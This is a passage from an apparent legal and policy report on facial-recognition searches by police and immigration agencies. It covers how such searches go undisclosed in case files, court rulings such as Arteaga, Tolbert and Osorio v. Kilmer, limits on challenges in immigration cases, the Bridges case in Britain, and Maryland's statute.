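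Miami police had kept a detailed log since 2020. They had run 2,500 searches in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions, and only about one in 16 of the people arrested had learned of the search. The true share may be higher, because the reporters couldn't contact everyone. Miami police also said that in some of these cases they had used the software for purposes other than identification, such as finding a suspect's social-media accounts, but didn't say in how many. Even if half the arrests were such cases, and nobody arrested in them had learned of the search, the share among the remaining arrests would be only about one in eight.

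The Miami log shows roughly one arrest for every 13 searches, a figure that is missing for the country as a whole. It can't show how many of those arrests were mistaken. Police had not told the local prosecutor's office about the search in the vast majority of the 186 cases, and the office said it could not commit to reviewing them all.

If police elsewhere disclose as little, the national count of at least 16 wrongful arrests must be too low by an unknown amount. A man who never learns that police ran a facial-recognition search will think a witness simply picked the wrong person, and so will anyone who later studies his case.

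After seeing the findings, Miami police said they would train officers to mention face searches in incident reports and would give prosecutors the details of past and future searches. Prosecutors would still decide what to pass on to defendants.

### How the search drops out of the file

Much of the wording the Post found was vague rather than false. Police in Pflugerville, Texas, wrote that they had learned a shoplifting suspect's name "by utilization of investigative databases". In Evansville, Indiana, police said they had identified a man from his tattooed arms, long hair and earlier booking photographs. A judge reading the Evansville report would probably assume an officer had recognised the man, and would have no reason to ask how good the probe image was.

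In Louisiana, a detective swore that he had been "advised by a credible source" to look at Randal Quran Reid. The source was facial-recognition software. Judges usually assess human sources by asking how they know what they claim and whether they have been right before. Calling software a source invites the judge to assume that someone has already checked. Similarly, a Florida judge was told that a police sergeant had identified Robert Dillon.

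When another force runs the search, as in the Lipps case, the investigator may have little more than a name to put in the file. The Post reported that officers in Austin and San Francisco, where local rules prohibit police from using facial recognition, had covertly asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. An officer who does this has a strong reason not to mention it. Austin has since rewritten its policy to forbid such requests.

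Clearview's contracts with several departments state that its results are not permitted as evidence in court or in "any court filing". This term could sensibly stop police from offering a match as proof, but an officer could also take it as a reason to leave the match out of a warrant affidavit, where the judge most needs to know about it. Some developers also require customers to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). If the alert comes from a company's own system, as it did at the Reno casino, the police may never receive the threshold or the score.

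The police department in Coral Springs, Florida, had an official policy of leaving facial-recognition leads out of its reports. It attached a message to each search result that began, "Please do not document this investigative lead". Its deputy chief said the department would disclose the source of a lead if asked in a criminal proceeding, but a defendant who has read only the police report wouldn't know to ask.

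A lineup result can replace the facial-recognition match in the case file. The trial judge in Arteaga's case held that the search had produced "nothing more than a photograph" and that the two employees' choices were the basis for his arrest. That matched the paperwork, but a reader who sees only the lineup result won't know that it may repeat the software's mistake.

Police can also withhold a face match from the judges who issue warrants. The ACLU's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* alleges that Maryland police concealed the match when they applied for the warrant against Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail.

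### What an immigration arrest leaves on paper

After an immigration arrest, an officer normally fills in Form I-213, the "Record of Deportable/Inadmissible Alien". It gives the person's name, nationality and immigration history, and describes how officers found and arrested him. In removal proceedings, an immigration judge decides whether the government may deport the person, and the government often relies on this form to prove that he isn't a citizen. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from these judges, has long treated the form as inherently trustworthy unless there is evidence that its contents are wrong or that officers obtained them by coercion. The officer who wrote it usually doesn't have to testify.

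An officer could name Mobile Fortify in the narrative, but it isn't publicly known how often officers do. An officer could also fill in every entry correctly without recording a false match. If the app returns the wrong identity for a man stopped in the street, and fingerprints taken at the detention centre then establish who he is, the form will give his real name and status but won't show that officers first detained him as someone else.

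The app keeps nothing on the phone, but the photographs and fingerprints go into CBP's Automated Targeting System, according to Biometric Update's account of the department's privacy analysis. DHS says in its inventory of AI systems that officers can also use the app to photograph identity documents and extract the text. The inventory describes the app's results as "possible matches", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a match is definitive.

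Keeping a photograph for 15 years lets the government search for the same face again, but it doesn't preserve the name the officer saw, the match score, the documents the person offered or the reason for the arrest. Searching with the photograph again wouldn't recover the original result, because the gallery and the algorithm will have changed. The published accounts of the privacy analysis mention no stored scores, thresholds or reasons. CBP may keep some of this information, since one of its officials testified about the names returned in Woodburn, according to 404 Media. The stored photograph would still help someone challenging the identification, if they could get it, because it would show how good the probe image was.

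The department's privacy officers concluded in the analysis that the app needed a full privacy assessment and a public notice under the Privacy Act of 1974. Such a notice explains how an agency creates, keeps and shares records about people, and how those people can challenge the records. According to Biometric Update, ICE instead relied on a 2019 assessment of another database, and that assessment covered biometrics only for people ICE already knew. An app for identifying strangers needs rules for people the agency had no record of before the scan.

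Local police may record even less. Biometric Update reports that officers using the Task Force Module receive either a text message telling them not to detain the person or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. A deputy could truthfully write that he had acted on information from ICE, without mentioning a face search. If he copied the code into his report, a lawyer could use it to trace the scan. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project says it is unclear whether anyone could audit the data from these searches or whether local police would have to disclose it.

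The records can also affect people after an encounter ends. Court records from Maine show that information ICE holds on a person can feed into CBP's border screening, according to *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026). A coalition of advocacy groups, quoted in Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*, says the public has no way to find out whether the department's systems produce systemic errors.

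### Do prosecutors have to disclose a face search?

In criminal cases, the main duty to disclose comes from Brady v. Maryland (1963). Prosecutors must disclose evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment, including evidence that would discredit a witness. They must also find out what the police and others acting for them in the case know. Courts disagree about whether these rules cover a face search, as the Post reported.

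A defendant may have to show that the missing records would have helped him, which is hard to do without seeing them. Jacksonville detectives arrested Willie Allen Lynch after a poor match, and he never received the photographs of the other people the software had suggested. A Florida appeal court rejected his Brady claim in 2018 because he could not show that those people resembled him.

In Arteaga's case, the New Jersey Appellate Division took the opposite view. Prosecutors argued that the records' value to the defence was speculative. The court replied that nobody, including the judges, could know whether the records would help Arteaga without seeing them. It treated the NYPD as part of the prosecution team because the NYPD had run the search at the request of the New Jersey authorities, and prosecutors had already obtained two of the 13 items from it. In June 2023, the court ordered prosecutors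 to produce the other 11. It did not exclude the witnesses' choices, but it noted that the real robber wasn't in the lineup if the match was wrong.

Arteaga never received the 11 items. The NYPD declined to provide them, according to the Post, and prosecutors said they couldn't provide them, largely because the match had been made outside the state. Prosecutors reduced the charges, and Arteaga pleaded guilty to second-degree robbery after nearly four years in jail. He maintains his innocence and says he wanted to get home to his children. The ruling may have helped others. Arteaga recalls that a stranger in a courthouse cell hugged him and said he was going home because of it. But public defenders told the New Jersey Monitor in 2024 that prosecutors were still withholding these records and telling them to subpoena the information themselves.

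A plea deal can end a case before the defense sees the search records. The Supreme Court held in United States v. Ruiz (2002) that, before a defendant pleads guilty, the Constitution doesn't require prosecutors to disclose evidence that would discredit witnesses. A defendant who is in jail awaiting trial may therefore have to choose between pleading guilty to go home and staying in jail to wait for records that might clear him.

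### If the match was only a lead

Police and prosecutors argue that they don't have to disclose a match used only as a lead, because the case rests on what they found afterwards. Pflugerville's spokeswoman said it was not protocol to list every tool, database and technique in a report. Detectives follow many tips that go nowhere, and they aren't expected to explain each one to the defence.

The New Jersey Supreme Court considered this argument in *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026), a case about a fatal shooting in Jersey City in June 2021. An informant watched footage recorded two blocks away, recognised a man he knew as "Fat Daddy" and gave police the man's Instagram username. An officer ran a search with the profile picture and reported a "positive match" for Miles. Miles's sister and former girlfriend later recognised him in stills from another camera. Nobody identified him as the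 shooter.

Prosecutors argued in the State of New Jersey's *Appellant's brief in support of motion* that the informant would have led police to the same witnesses without the search, and that none of these witnesses had seen a photograph from it. The state's police chiefs told the court that the technology had played "only a minimal role" (NJSACOP, 2025). This argument is much stronger in Miles's case than in Arteaga's, because Miles's sister and former girlfriend knew his face well, while the shop employees in Arteaga's case were choosing a stranger from lineups built around the match.

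But prosecutors can't settle that question just by calling the match a lead. The New Jersey Appellate Division had already cited a case in which the prosecution said a bullet-comparison expert had based his conclusion on a traditional microscope, but the expert admitted that he couldn't reach a conclusion until he had used new software. Similarly, a detective may sincerely believe that a case rests on his witnesses, even though he asked them about a particular person because of the facial-recognition search.

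The records in Miles also show how much the words "positive match" can leave out. Prosecutors said in the State of New Jersey's *Appellant's response to amicus brief* (2026) that they had handed over the officer's report, the Instagram picture and the candidate list. The defence received two lists of ten. Miles was eighth on one. Five different photographs of him filled the first five places on the other, which is good evidence that the Instagram picture showed him. The New Jersey State Police had no record of the request, and it was unclear where the lists had come from. Neither side could say which list deserved more trust without knowing which software and gallery had produced each one.

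On 24 June 2026 the court unanimously ordered the state to disclose which tools it had used and how, including the software's name and version, published error rates, the database, the operator, the original probe and any edited copies. The court reasoned that the records might help Miles challenge the witnesses, criticise the investigation or point to another suspect. The third reason is weaker than it looks, because the probe was a profile picture and the other candidates were at most other possible owners of the account.

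The justices refused to make Arteaga's 13 items a checklist for every case. Source code and other trade secrets require a separate inquiry, in which a defendant must show a particular need once the other side has shown good cause for secrecy. Miles's own lawyer said he didn't know whether the code would help. EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) describes the ruling as covering any use of the technology in criminal cases, but the court said only that such basic information would be the minimum "in most cases". The court left the trial judge to decide what should happen if the state still failed to produce the information, which was the problem that had defeated Arteaga.

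Even the state's Attorney General had accepted that prosecutors should disclose basic information such as the probe image and the matches. Disclosing this takes little effort and lets the defence test whether the search really was unimportant.

A statute can require disclosure of a search without anyone having to argue over whether it would help the defence. Colorado passed such a law in 2022, and Washington State and Maryland also have disclosure laws. Police in Arvada, Colorado, gave the Post documents showing that they had disclosed every use of facial recognition since the law passed. One department's record doesn't show how well the law works across the state, but it weakens the claim that disclosure is impractical.

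These duties apply to criminal prosecutions. Removal proceedings are civil, and people in them have no general right to discovery. Someone who suspects that a scan led to his arrest usually has to request his file from the government, and may receive a Form I-213 that doesn't mention the app.

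## What can the person who was identified contest?

A person who learns that police ran a face search still needs someone with the power to act on his objection. An American suspect may get four chances to object: to the officer who stops him, to a court that reviews the warrant, to the trial judge, and in a lawsuit afterwards. Each has its own test, and describing the match as "only a lead" helps the police in some and hurts them in others.

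### At the stop

A lead can be enough for a stop, because reasonable suspicion is a low standard. In Kansas v. Glover (2020), a deputy stopped a truck because its registered owner had a revoked licence, although the deputy hadn't seen who was driving. The Supreme Court upheld the stop because he could assume the owner was driving until something suggested otherwise. The court wrote that he would have had no grounds for the stop if he had known the owner was in his sixties and seen that the driver was a woman in her twenties.

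Police could defend a brief stop after a strong face match in the same way. The person's best answer is a fact that contradicts the match, such as a scar or a licence in another name. But the officer who made the stop decides how much weight to give that fact, and a judge will review that decision only later, if at all.

Objecting to the scan itself is harder. The Supreme Court wrote in United States v. Dionisio (1973) that nobody can reasonably expect "that his face will be a mystery to the world". A lawyer can reply that an officer learns far more from searching millions of stored pictures than from a glance. The court's 2018 decision in Carpenter, which required a warrant for a phone's location history, gives that reply some support.

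A correct match doesn't make an unlawful arrest lawful either. Reason (2024) reviewed a case in which Miami police used facial recognition to identify a homeless man who had refused to give his name, and then arrested him. Learning his name gave the officer no evidence of a crime, and prosecutors quickly dropped the case because the officer had lacked probable cause.

### What the judge wasn't told

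Courts presume that a warrant affidavit is true. To defeat one under Franks v. Delaware (1978), a defendant must show that the officer made a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, not just carelessly, and that the rest of the affidavit would not establish probable cause. Ohio courts consider an officer reckless if he had serious doubts about what he wrote, and they treat an omission as a false statement if he meant it to mislead the judge or was reckless about whether it would.

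The words "only a lead" on a search result help the defendant, because an officer who read them will find it hard to explain why he told a judge that he had an identification.

This is the dispute in State v. Tolbert, a Cleveland murder case. On the evening of 14 February 2024, someone robbed and shot Blake Story, who walked home and died there. ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025) recounts that a camera filmed the attack, but not clearly enough for police to identify anyone. Five days later they had no suspect. They then watched footage of a man walking from a building about a block away to a convenience store, and thought he looked like the killer. A regional intelligence centre that serves police searched Clearview AI with this second video and got back eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert.

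Even a correct match would show only that Tolbert had walked to the shop. The officers connected him to the shooting themselves, by comparing two videos, one of which was too poor to identify anybody.

The centre's email to police called Tolbert a "likely match" with similar facial features, and each page carried a warning that the results were leads police had to verify. The detective wrote in his affidavit that police had "received an identification". He did not mention facial recognition or the other people in the results, according to a brief that the ACLU and other groups filed in April 2026. A judge signed a warrant to search Tolbert's apartment, where police found a handgun.

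At a hearing in January 2025, Judge Richard McMonagle excluded the evidence police had found. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that he compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which can't establish probable cause by itself. The comparison is only partly right, because an expert can measure how often a facial-recognition program makes mistakes, but nobody can test an anonymous informant. The judge who signed the warrant couldn't ask about error rates, though, because he didn't know that police had used facial recognition.

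McMonagle also relied on Clearview's statement that its results are not for use in court filings. This is a weaker reason, because a supplier's terms don't determine what the Constitution requires, although they can show what the detective knew.

The state appealed, and on 25 September 2025 the Eighth District Court of Appeals reversed the decision without approving the search. Bloomberg Law reported that the trial judge had not properly stated his reasons. He had not decided, as Franks requires, whether the detective misled the other judge intentionally or recklessly, or whether the remaining facts were enough for a warrant. The appeals court sent the case back for those two findings, and the parties had to submit proposed findings to the trial court that November. By April 2026 the case was before the appeals court again, with the ACLU asking it to uphold the suppression of the evidence.

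The state argues that the face match had no bearing on probable cause, because officers had seen the man enter and leave the building. The ACLU replies that the building has several apartments. The match gave police Tolbert's name, which they used to learn that he was on parole at Apartment 1. The state now says that the door he used leads only to that apartment, but that detail wasn't in the affidavit. If the court accepts the state's argument, it can uphold the warrant without ruling on facial recognition.

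Ohio law gives Tolbert a second argument. In State v. Castagnola (2015), the state's Supreme Court held that an officer who presents his own inference as a fact takes over a decision that belongs to the judge. The ACLU argues that "identification" was such an inference, because the detective reached it by combining the search result with other information. If the inference was important and complex, and the officer hid it deliberately or with conscious indifference, the court must exclude the evidence without asking whether the other facts would have been enough. If he was negligent, the court removes the inference, inserts the missing facts and reads the affidavit again. This rule is stricter on police than Franks, and defendants in other states may not have an equivalent.

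Excluding evidence helps a defendant only if police found some. It would have done little for Angela Lipps, because Fargo police had no stolen goods or false cards from her home to use against her. An unlawful arrest doesn't by itself end a prosecution either, so she had to show that she was somewhere else.

### Before trial

Tolbert's lawyer could attack the warrant because prosecutors eventually gave him the search results. He read Clearview's disclaimer only then, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*. The same report says that under Cuyahoga County's contract with Clearview, the regional centre ran 975 searches for 158 police agencies in just under six months, mostly in theft and fraud cases. Officials would not name the agencies, so a defence lawyer in one of those cases may not know there was a search to ask about.

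A defendant who knows that police used facial recognition can ask the trial judge to keep the match from the jury. In May 2020, during the unrest after the murder of George Floyd, a man carried a television out of a clinic in Saint Paul, Minnesota. Police sent a still from the security footage to an analyst at the sheriff's office in neighbouring Hennepin County, who ran a search with a program called FaceVACS. Prosecutors charged Gerald Archambault with burglary. His lawyers challenged the search under Minnesota's test for scientific evidence, which requires that experts generally accept the technique and that it was reliable in the case at hand.

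Judge Andrew Gordon heard a full day of argument and evidence, and ruled in September 2024, almost exactly four years after the charge. He wrote in his order, which the ACLU attached to its Tolbert brief, that the software and the process used to reach a lead "do not reliably and consistently produce accurate results". He excluded the facial-recognition evidence, but held that a separate tip to police identifying the man as Archambault was enough for the case to continue.

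Gordon's order is one trial court's view of one program and the way one office used it in 2020. It also shows that a defendant who wins may gain little, because prosecutors who have a tip or a witness can proceed without the match.

The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, published part of a New York ruling about a man accused of stealing packages from a Manhattan mail room in September 2019. Police had run a facial-recognition search on stills from the security cameras and found a single "possible match". The man's lawyer asked the court to bar prosecutors from using the match, but they may not have wanted to show it to the jury at all. The police report already stated prominently that the match was only a lead and did not create probable cause. Prosecutors who take that position can leave the software out of the trial and call a witness who recognises the defendant.

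Calling the match a lead then helps the prosecution. Prosecutors can say that its reliability doesn't matter because they aren't asking the jury to rely on it. A defendant who thinks the match led a witness to choose him may want the jury to hear about it. He needs the search records for that, which is why the disclosure order in State v. Arteaga mattered.

He can also ask the judge to exclude the witness's identification. Under the Supreme Court's decisions, he must show that the police used an unnecessarily suggestive procedure and that it made a mistaken identification very likely. This can be hard to show when a lineup follows a false match, because the police may have shown the witness six photographs, given neutral instructions and said nothing about the software.

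### Alain Vizcay Osorio and the "investigative tools"

In early November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in Osorio v. Kilmer that a detective may not leave the assessment of probable cause to AI. The fullest account of the case is *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, from the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial.

On 30 August 2024, a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The cashier thought his Texas driving licence was fake and refused. A few weeks later a Florence detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran a clear still of the man's face from the bank's cameras through facial recognition. The software linked it to a booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a picture on a Facebook profile under a third name. Kilmer concluded, for reasons that are not on record, that the profile belonged to Osorio.

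In the images in the court file, Osorio and the man at the bank have little in common except that both are Black men with facial hair. Their heads, features, haircuts and complexions differ. Kilmer nevertheless swore that he had found the booking photograph "using investigative tools" and compared it with the video, and that the two men matched.

Osorio lived in Nebraska. Police in Florida arrested him on the Kentucky warrant on 9 January 2025, and he was in custody until he made bail on 24 January. A grand jury indicted him in March. In May prosecutors dropped the charges for good, because he had shown that he was at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

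He sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution under section 1983, the federal statute that lets people claim damages from state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. Kilmer asked Judge S. Chad Meredith to rule in his favor on the written claims alone, before either side gathered evidence, but Meredith refused.

Meredith held that the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches and arrests, forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) takes the quoted words from Reuters. A warrant normally protects the officer who obtained it, but Meredith applied the exception for misleading statements, which the Ohio courts must also apply in Tolbert. Kilmer's statement described the crime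 but, apart from the "investigative tools" and the claimed match, gave no reason to suspect Osorio of it.

Florence's police policy described AI facial recognition as guidance that could not establish probable cause without further investigation. Breaking a department's rule doesn't in itself violate the Constitution, but Meredith treated the policy as notice to the detective, Kilmer, that he couldn't rely on the software alone. Kilmer cited an appeals court decision that an officer doesn't make an unlawful arrest merely by failing to verify information. Meredith answered that the information in that case came from an FBI file and that nobody had accused the officer of misleading a judge.

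The harder question was qualified immunity, which depends on whether the right was clearly established at the time. To show that it was, plaintiffs usually have to find an earlier decision with similar facts. The first people harmed by a new technology can lose because nobody was harmed in the same way before them. Kilmer argued that Osorio had cited no case barring officers from basing probable cause on facial recognition alone.

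Meredith found the principle in two earlier decisions by the regional appeals court. One forbids officers to base probable cause on unreliable evidence, and the other protects people from arrests based on officers' recklessly false statements. He added that Osorio would win on this point even without those decisions, since any reasonable officer would have known the conduct was unlawful. He imagined a detective who walks down a street and consults a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each person he passes. When it answers yes, the detective applies for a warrant and writes that he used "investigative tools".

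Meredith conceded that facial recognition is probably more reliable than a Magic 8 Ball. The toy's answer has no connection with the person, while a face search makes the man it names far more likely to be the culprit than a stranger chosen at random. In another case, police could argue that some matches are enough for probable cause on their own. Probable cause doesn't require even odds, and in the calculations near the start, nearly all reported matches were correct when the gallery was small and the false match rate very low. But an officer making that argument would have to tell the judge what software and gallery he had used. Kilmer told the judge neither, and the man in the photograph didn't look much like the man in the video.

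The ruling also leaves open what would count as corroboration. Kilmer said he had compared the pictures himself, but Meredith concluded that, on the facts Osorio alleges, Kilmer had exercised no independent judgement. A careful comparison by a trained examiner would be a different case, though it would still test only the resemblance the software had found.

The case is at an early stage, so Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. He wrote that the evidence might show more than Osorio alleges, in which case Kilmer could still receive immunity. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Meredith gave him 14 days to answer the amended complaint and set a hearing on the timetable for 19 November. An officer can also appeal a refusal of immunity before trial. For now the decision binds no other judge, although lawyers for Lipps and Dillon will surely cite it.

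### When a witness agreed with the software

Porcha Woodruff lost a similar suit 15 months earlier. She too sued the investigator who had prepared the warrant, and her case came under the same federal appeals court, but the carjacking victim had picked her from a lineup. Judge Judith Levy wrote that Woodruff's arrest and time in jail "are troubling for many reasons", White reported for the Associated Press in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*. Levy dismissed the case because Woodruff had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The officer had not been immediately aware of evidence that ruled Woodruff out.

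The two rulings are compatible because Levy decided her case after the parties had gathered evidence, while Meredith had only Osorio's allegations. Together, though, they give detectives an incentive to follow a match with a lineup, since a match alone can expose an officer to damages and adding a lineup can protect him. That should worry people with common faces, because the Notre Dame experiment suggests that a witness's choice adds little when the suspect is a lookalike.

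Robert Dillon's suit falls between the two. The restaurant manager picked him from six photographs, which makes his case resemble Woodruff's, but the ACLU alleges that the detective left several facts he knew that pointed away from Dillon out of the affidavit. The lawyers argue that "no reasonable magistrate" would have found probable cause had those facts been included. A judge would have to decide whether the manager's choice would still have established probable cause alongside them. The plate-reader result alone wouldn't defeat the warrant. The poor probe image, the scar and the claim that a man from Fort Myers was a regular customer 300 miles away would matter more.

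Settlement can bring money sooner. Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000. According to White, the city also offered to settle with Woodruff before Levy's decision, but they reached no agreement and the court awarded her nothing.

### Suing the city

A city can't claim qualified immunity, but it isn't automatically liable for what its officers do. A plaintiff has to show that the violation came from the city's own policy or custom, or from a failure to train officers that amounted to deliberate indifference.

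A written policy that a match is only a lead can shift blame from the city to the officer. The policy hurt Kilmer because it showed what he should have known, and it would help Florence to say that he had disobeyed it. The Pinellas sheriff's office used this argument when it put liability solely on officers who misuse its results. A department can therefore reduce its own risk by adding one sentence to a manual, which leaves the officer with the remaining liability. To make the city pay, a plaintiff must show that the policy had no effect in practice, because nobody taught officers what else to check or because supervisors routinely accepted matches.

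Reno had no such sentence. Killinger's lawyers have asked the judge to find the city liable without a trial, Biometric Update reports. They rely partly on the arresting officer's evidence about local custom. The ACLU and the Innocence Project support them, arguing that the lack of training makes the city liable. An expert for Killinger says the arrest would have broken Nevada law even if Killinger had been the man the casino banned. If a court agrees, Reno could lose without any finding on the software's accuracy.

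### Why immigration detainees can contest less

Removal proceedings are civil, so the protections of a criminal trial mostly don't apply. A person may have a lawyer, but federal law doesn't require the government to pay for one. Somebody in detention may have to gather documents, challenge a government form and explain a face search to a judge alone, perhaps in a second language.

He also has little chance of excluding evidence from an unlawful stop. In INS v. Lopez-Mendoza (1984), the Supreme Court decided 5–4 that the rule excluding unlawfully obtained evidence does not generally apply in deportation cases. The majority thought that applying the rule there would deter few violations, because the government can often prove its case with other evidence and the immigration service had its own rules against unlawful arrests. The court also stated that an unlawful arrest is never grounds for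 suppressing a person's identity itself.

That statement matters for face scans because a scan provides an identity. Suppose an officer photographs a man without any lawful reason to stop him, and Mobile Fortify returns the right name. The government can then produce his old visa file. Because the file existed before the stop, the government will argue that it isn't a product of the scan. Some courts read the statement more narrowly, to mean only that an unlawful arrest doesn't deprive a court of power over the person. They would let him challenge the evidence that linked him to the file.

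The justices left open the possibility of excluding evidence obtained through egregious violations. Several federal appeals courts now exclude evidence in such cases, and some have said that a stop based on race alone would qualify. The person therefore has to prove what the officer was thinking before he took out the phone. A wrong match is hard to fit into this exception because an officer who honestly believed it may have made an ordinary mistake.

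A wrongly matched citizen has nothing to suppress, but he has a better defence because the government must prove that he is not a citizen. However, the Form I-213 may be its only evidence, and he has to find something that contradicts the form while he is in detention.

Damages are also hard to get. Section 1983 doesn't apply to federal officers acting under federal law. The Supreme Court allowed some suits against them in Bivens (1971), but in Egbert v. Boule (2022) it refused to extend Bivens to a Border Patrol agent and made any further extension very unlikely. The person can instead sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act for wrongs such as false imprisonment, and the government, rather than the officer, pays any damages. The person must first file a claim with the agency within two years, and a judge decides the case without a jury.

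These limits can also apply to local police who use the app. Congress provided that local officers who enforce immigration law under 287(g) agreements count as acting under federal authority when a court decides whether they are liable. A deputy who arrests someone after a false match in a robbery inquiry can face a suit like Osorio's, but he may have the protections of a federal officer if he makes the same mistake with ICE's Task Force Module.

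### Habeas corpus and class actions

Habeas corpus is faster than any suit for damages, and the judge can order the person's release. A lawyer normally has to file the petition in the federal district where the person is held at the time of filing. That court keeps its power over the case if the person is later transferred, so it helps to file within hours of the arrest, before a transfer forces the lawyer to file elsewhere. M-J-M-A-'s lawyers in Oregon filed on the day of her arrest.

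A judge in a habeas case decides whether the detention is lawful, which is a narrower question than whether the scan was right. If fingerprints have since shown that the government has a valid reason to hold the person, the false match that began the encounter may no longer matter. Release also does not correct the record, so the next officer who scans the person may see the same wrong name.

People who bring a class action can ask a court to order officers to change how they treat everyone, but the Supreme Court has made such orders harder to keep. In July 2025, a federal judge barred immigration agents in the Los Angeles area from stopping people solely because of their apparent race or ethnicity, language or accent, location, type of work, or any combination of these. The Supreme Court suspended that order in September, in Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo, while the government appealed. The majority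 gave no reasons.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing separately, thought that ethnicity alone could not justify a stop but could count alongside other facts. He thought that people who had been stopped once probably couldn't get an injunction without showing that agents were likely to stop them again. He also wrote that citizens and others lawfully in the country go free after a brief encounter. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, described agents who had seized people by force and had not accepted their answers.

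Neither opinion deals with face scans, so the decision doesn't authorise officers to treat a match as proof. But it makes stops easier to justify, which gives officers more chances to use the app. Kavanaugh's reasoning depends on officers believing people who can show their status. If officers give the app's result more weight than a birth certificate, as Bennie Thompson says ICE officials told him, a wrongly matched citizen won't go free after a brief encounter.

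The Oregon order in M-J-M-A-'s case avoids part of this difficulty because it concerns arrests without a warrant rather than the reasons for a stop. Congress has barred lower courts from issuing class-wide injunctions against several parts of the detention and removal system, but the bar does not cover the statute on warrantless arrests. A lawyer who wants to limit Mobile Fortify may do better to challenge the arrest that follows a scan than the scan itself.

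### Challenges in Britain

In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime volunteer, as he passed London Bridge station. By his account, officers held him for about 20 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them identification. Most false alerts in London seem to be resolved more easily, but nothing guarantees that an officer will accept identification.

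A person in Thompson's position can sue for false imprisonment, and the police then have to justify the detention. English law has no qualified immunity, so he doesn't need an earlier case with similar facts. He can also ask for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body's rules and decisions are lawful. Thompson sought judicial review with Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, and they argued that the force's policy gave officers too much freedom to decide where to put the cameras.

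The Court of Appeal decided R (Bridges) v South Wales Police in August 2020. Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, said that police cameras had scanned him in a Cardiff shopping street in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. He could challenge the system because it had processed his face, even though it had never matched him to anyone. An American who wants damages, by contrast, has to wait until a match harms him.

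He won on three of his five grounds. The court held that the force's rules gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force's data-protection assessment was inadequate and that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court rejected his argument that the scanning was disproportionate. It declared that the force had acted unlawfully but did not ban live facial recognition.

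South Wales Police answered the complaint about bias by saying that officers compared the faces before they stopped anyone. The judges did not accept that this human review was enough to satisfy the force's equality duty. They observed that people also make mistakes, particularly in identification, as English courts have long known. The force had to examine the software itself, even though the supplier would not reveal which photographs it had used for training.

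## Which rules make the human check count?

In Bridges, the Court of Appeal held that a human check did not excuse the police from examining the software, but it did not say what would make such a check effective. American lawmakers and police departments have written rules to try to make it effective. The simplest rules forbid officers from relying on a match alone. Others require separate evidence before a lineup or an arrest, more than one reviewer, or tests of the software before officers use it.

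### "Not the sole basis"

Police departments have long warned officers that a match alone cannot justify an arrest. The ACLU of Maryland told the Maryland State Police in a letter that officers had received this warning in most of the known wrongful arrests. The search result that led New Jersey police to arrest Nijeer Parks included the words "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD, NOT PROBABLE CAUSE TO MAKE AN ARREST". Detroit's 2019 policy had a similar warning in capitals, but Detroit police still arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023. Florence and Jacksonville Beach also had such policies when their detectives sought warrants for Alain Vizcay Osorio and Robert Dillon.

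Some of these officers may have believed they were complying. An officer can satisfy the rule with any evidence beyond the match, however weak. A witness's choice from a lineup counts, and a detective's comparison of two photographs may count too, although both rely mostly on the same resemblance that the software found.

Under a Maryland statute, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 182*, a facial-recognition match "may not serve as the sole basis to establish probable cause" or a positive identification. Police must support the match with "additional, independently obtained evidence" establishing either one. The statute took effect on 1 October 2024, after the House of Delegates passed it by 136 votes to none (Maryland General Assembly, *Criminal Procedure*, 2024).

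Read literally, the second sentence requires enough other evidence to justify an arrest without the match. But the statute does not define "independently obtained", so a detective could argue that a lineup qualifies because the witness, not the software, made the choice. The ACLU asked the state police to close this gap in the model policy that every Maryland department using the technology must follow. It proposed two rules from Detroit, one requiring evidence before a lineup and one barring arrests that rest on a match plus a lineup.

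The state police adopted neither. *Safeguards Absent in Maryland Facial Recognition Policy*, an article in Government Technology, reports that the policy largely mirrors the statute. The published text is the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). Its notice accompanying each search result tells officers that a match needs "additional, independently obtained evidence", but omits the statute's requirement that this evidence itself establish probable cause or an identification. The statute still binds them, but an officer who reads only the notice will think less evidence is enough.

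Maryland's other provisions may prevent more wrongful arrests than the sole-basis rule. Police may run searches only when investigating listed crimes, mostly violent ones, and may not tell a witness that the software picked the suspect. If they run a search for an unlisted crime, or use a result that no trained person has independently verified, prosecutors generally can't use the result or the evidence that came from it. This penalty doesn't cover violations of the sole-basis rule, which is in a different section of the statute. A suspect whose arrest rests on a match and a lineup has to rely on the ordinary law of warrants. Departments must audit their compliance every year, and anyone may sue to make a department obey the statute, though not for damages.

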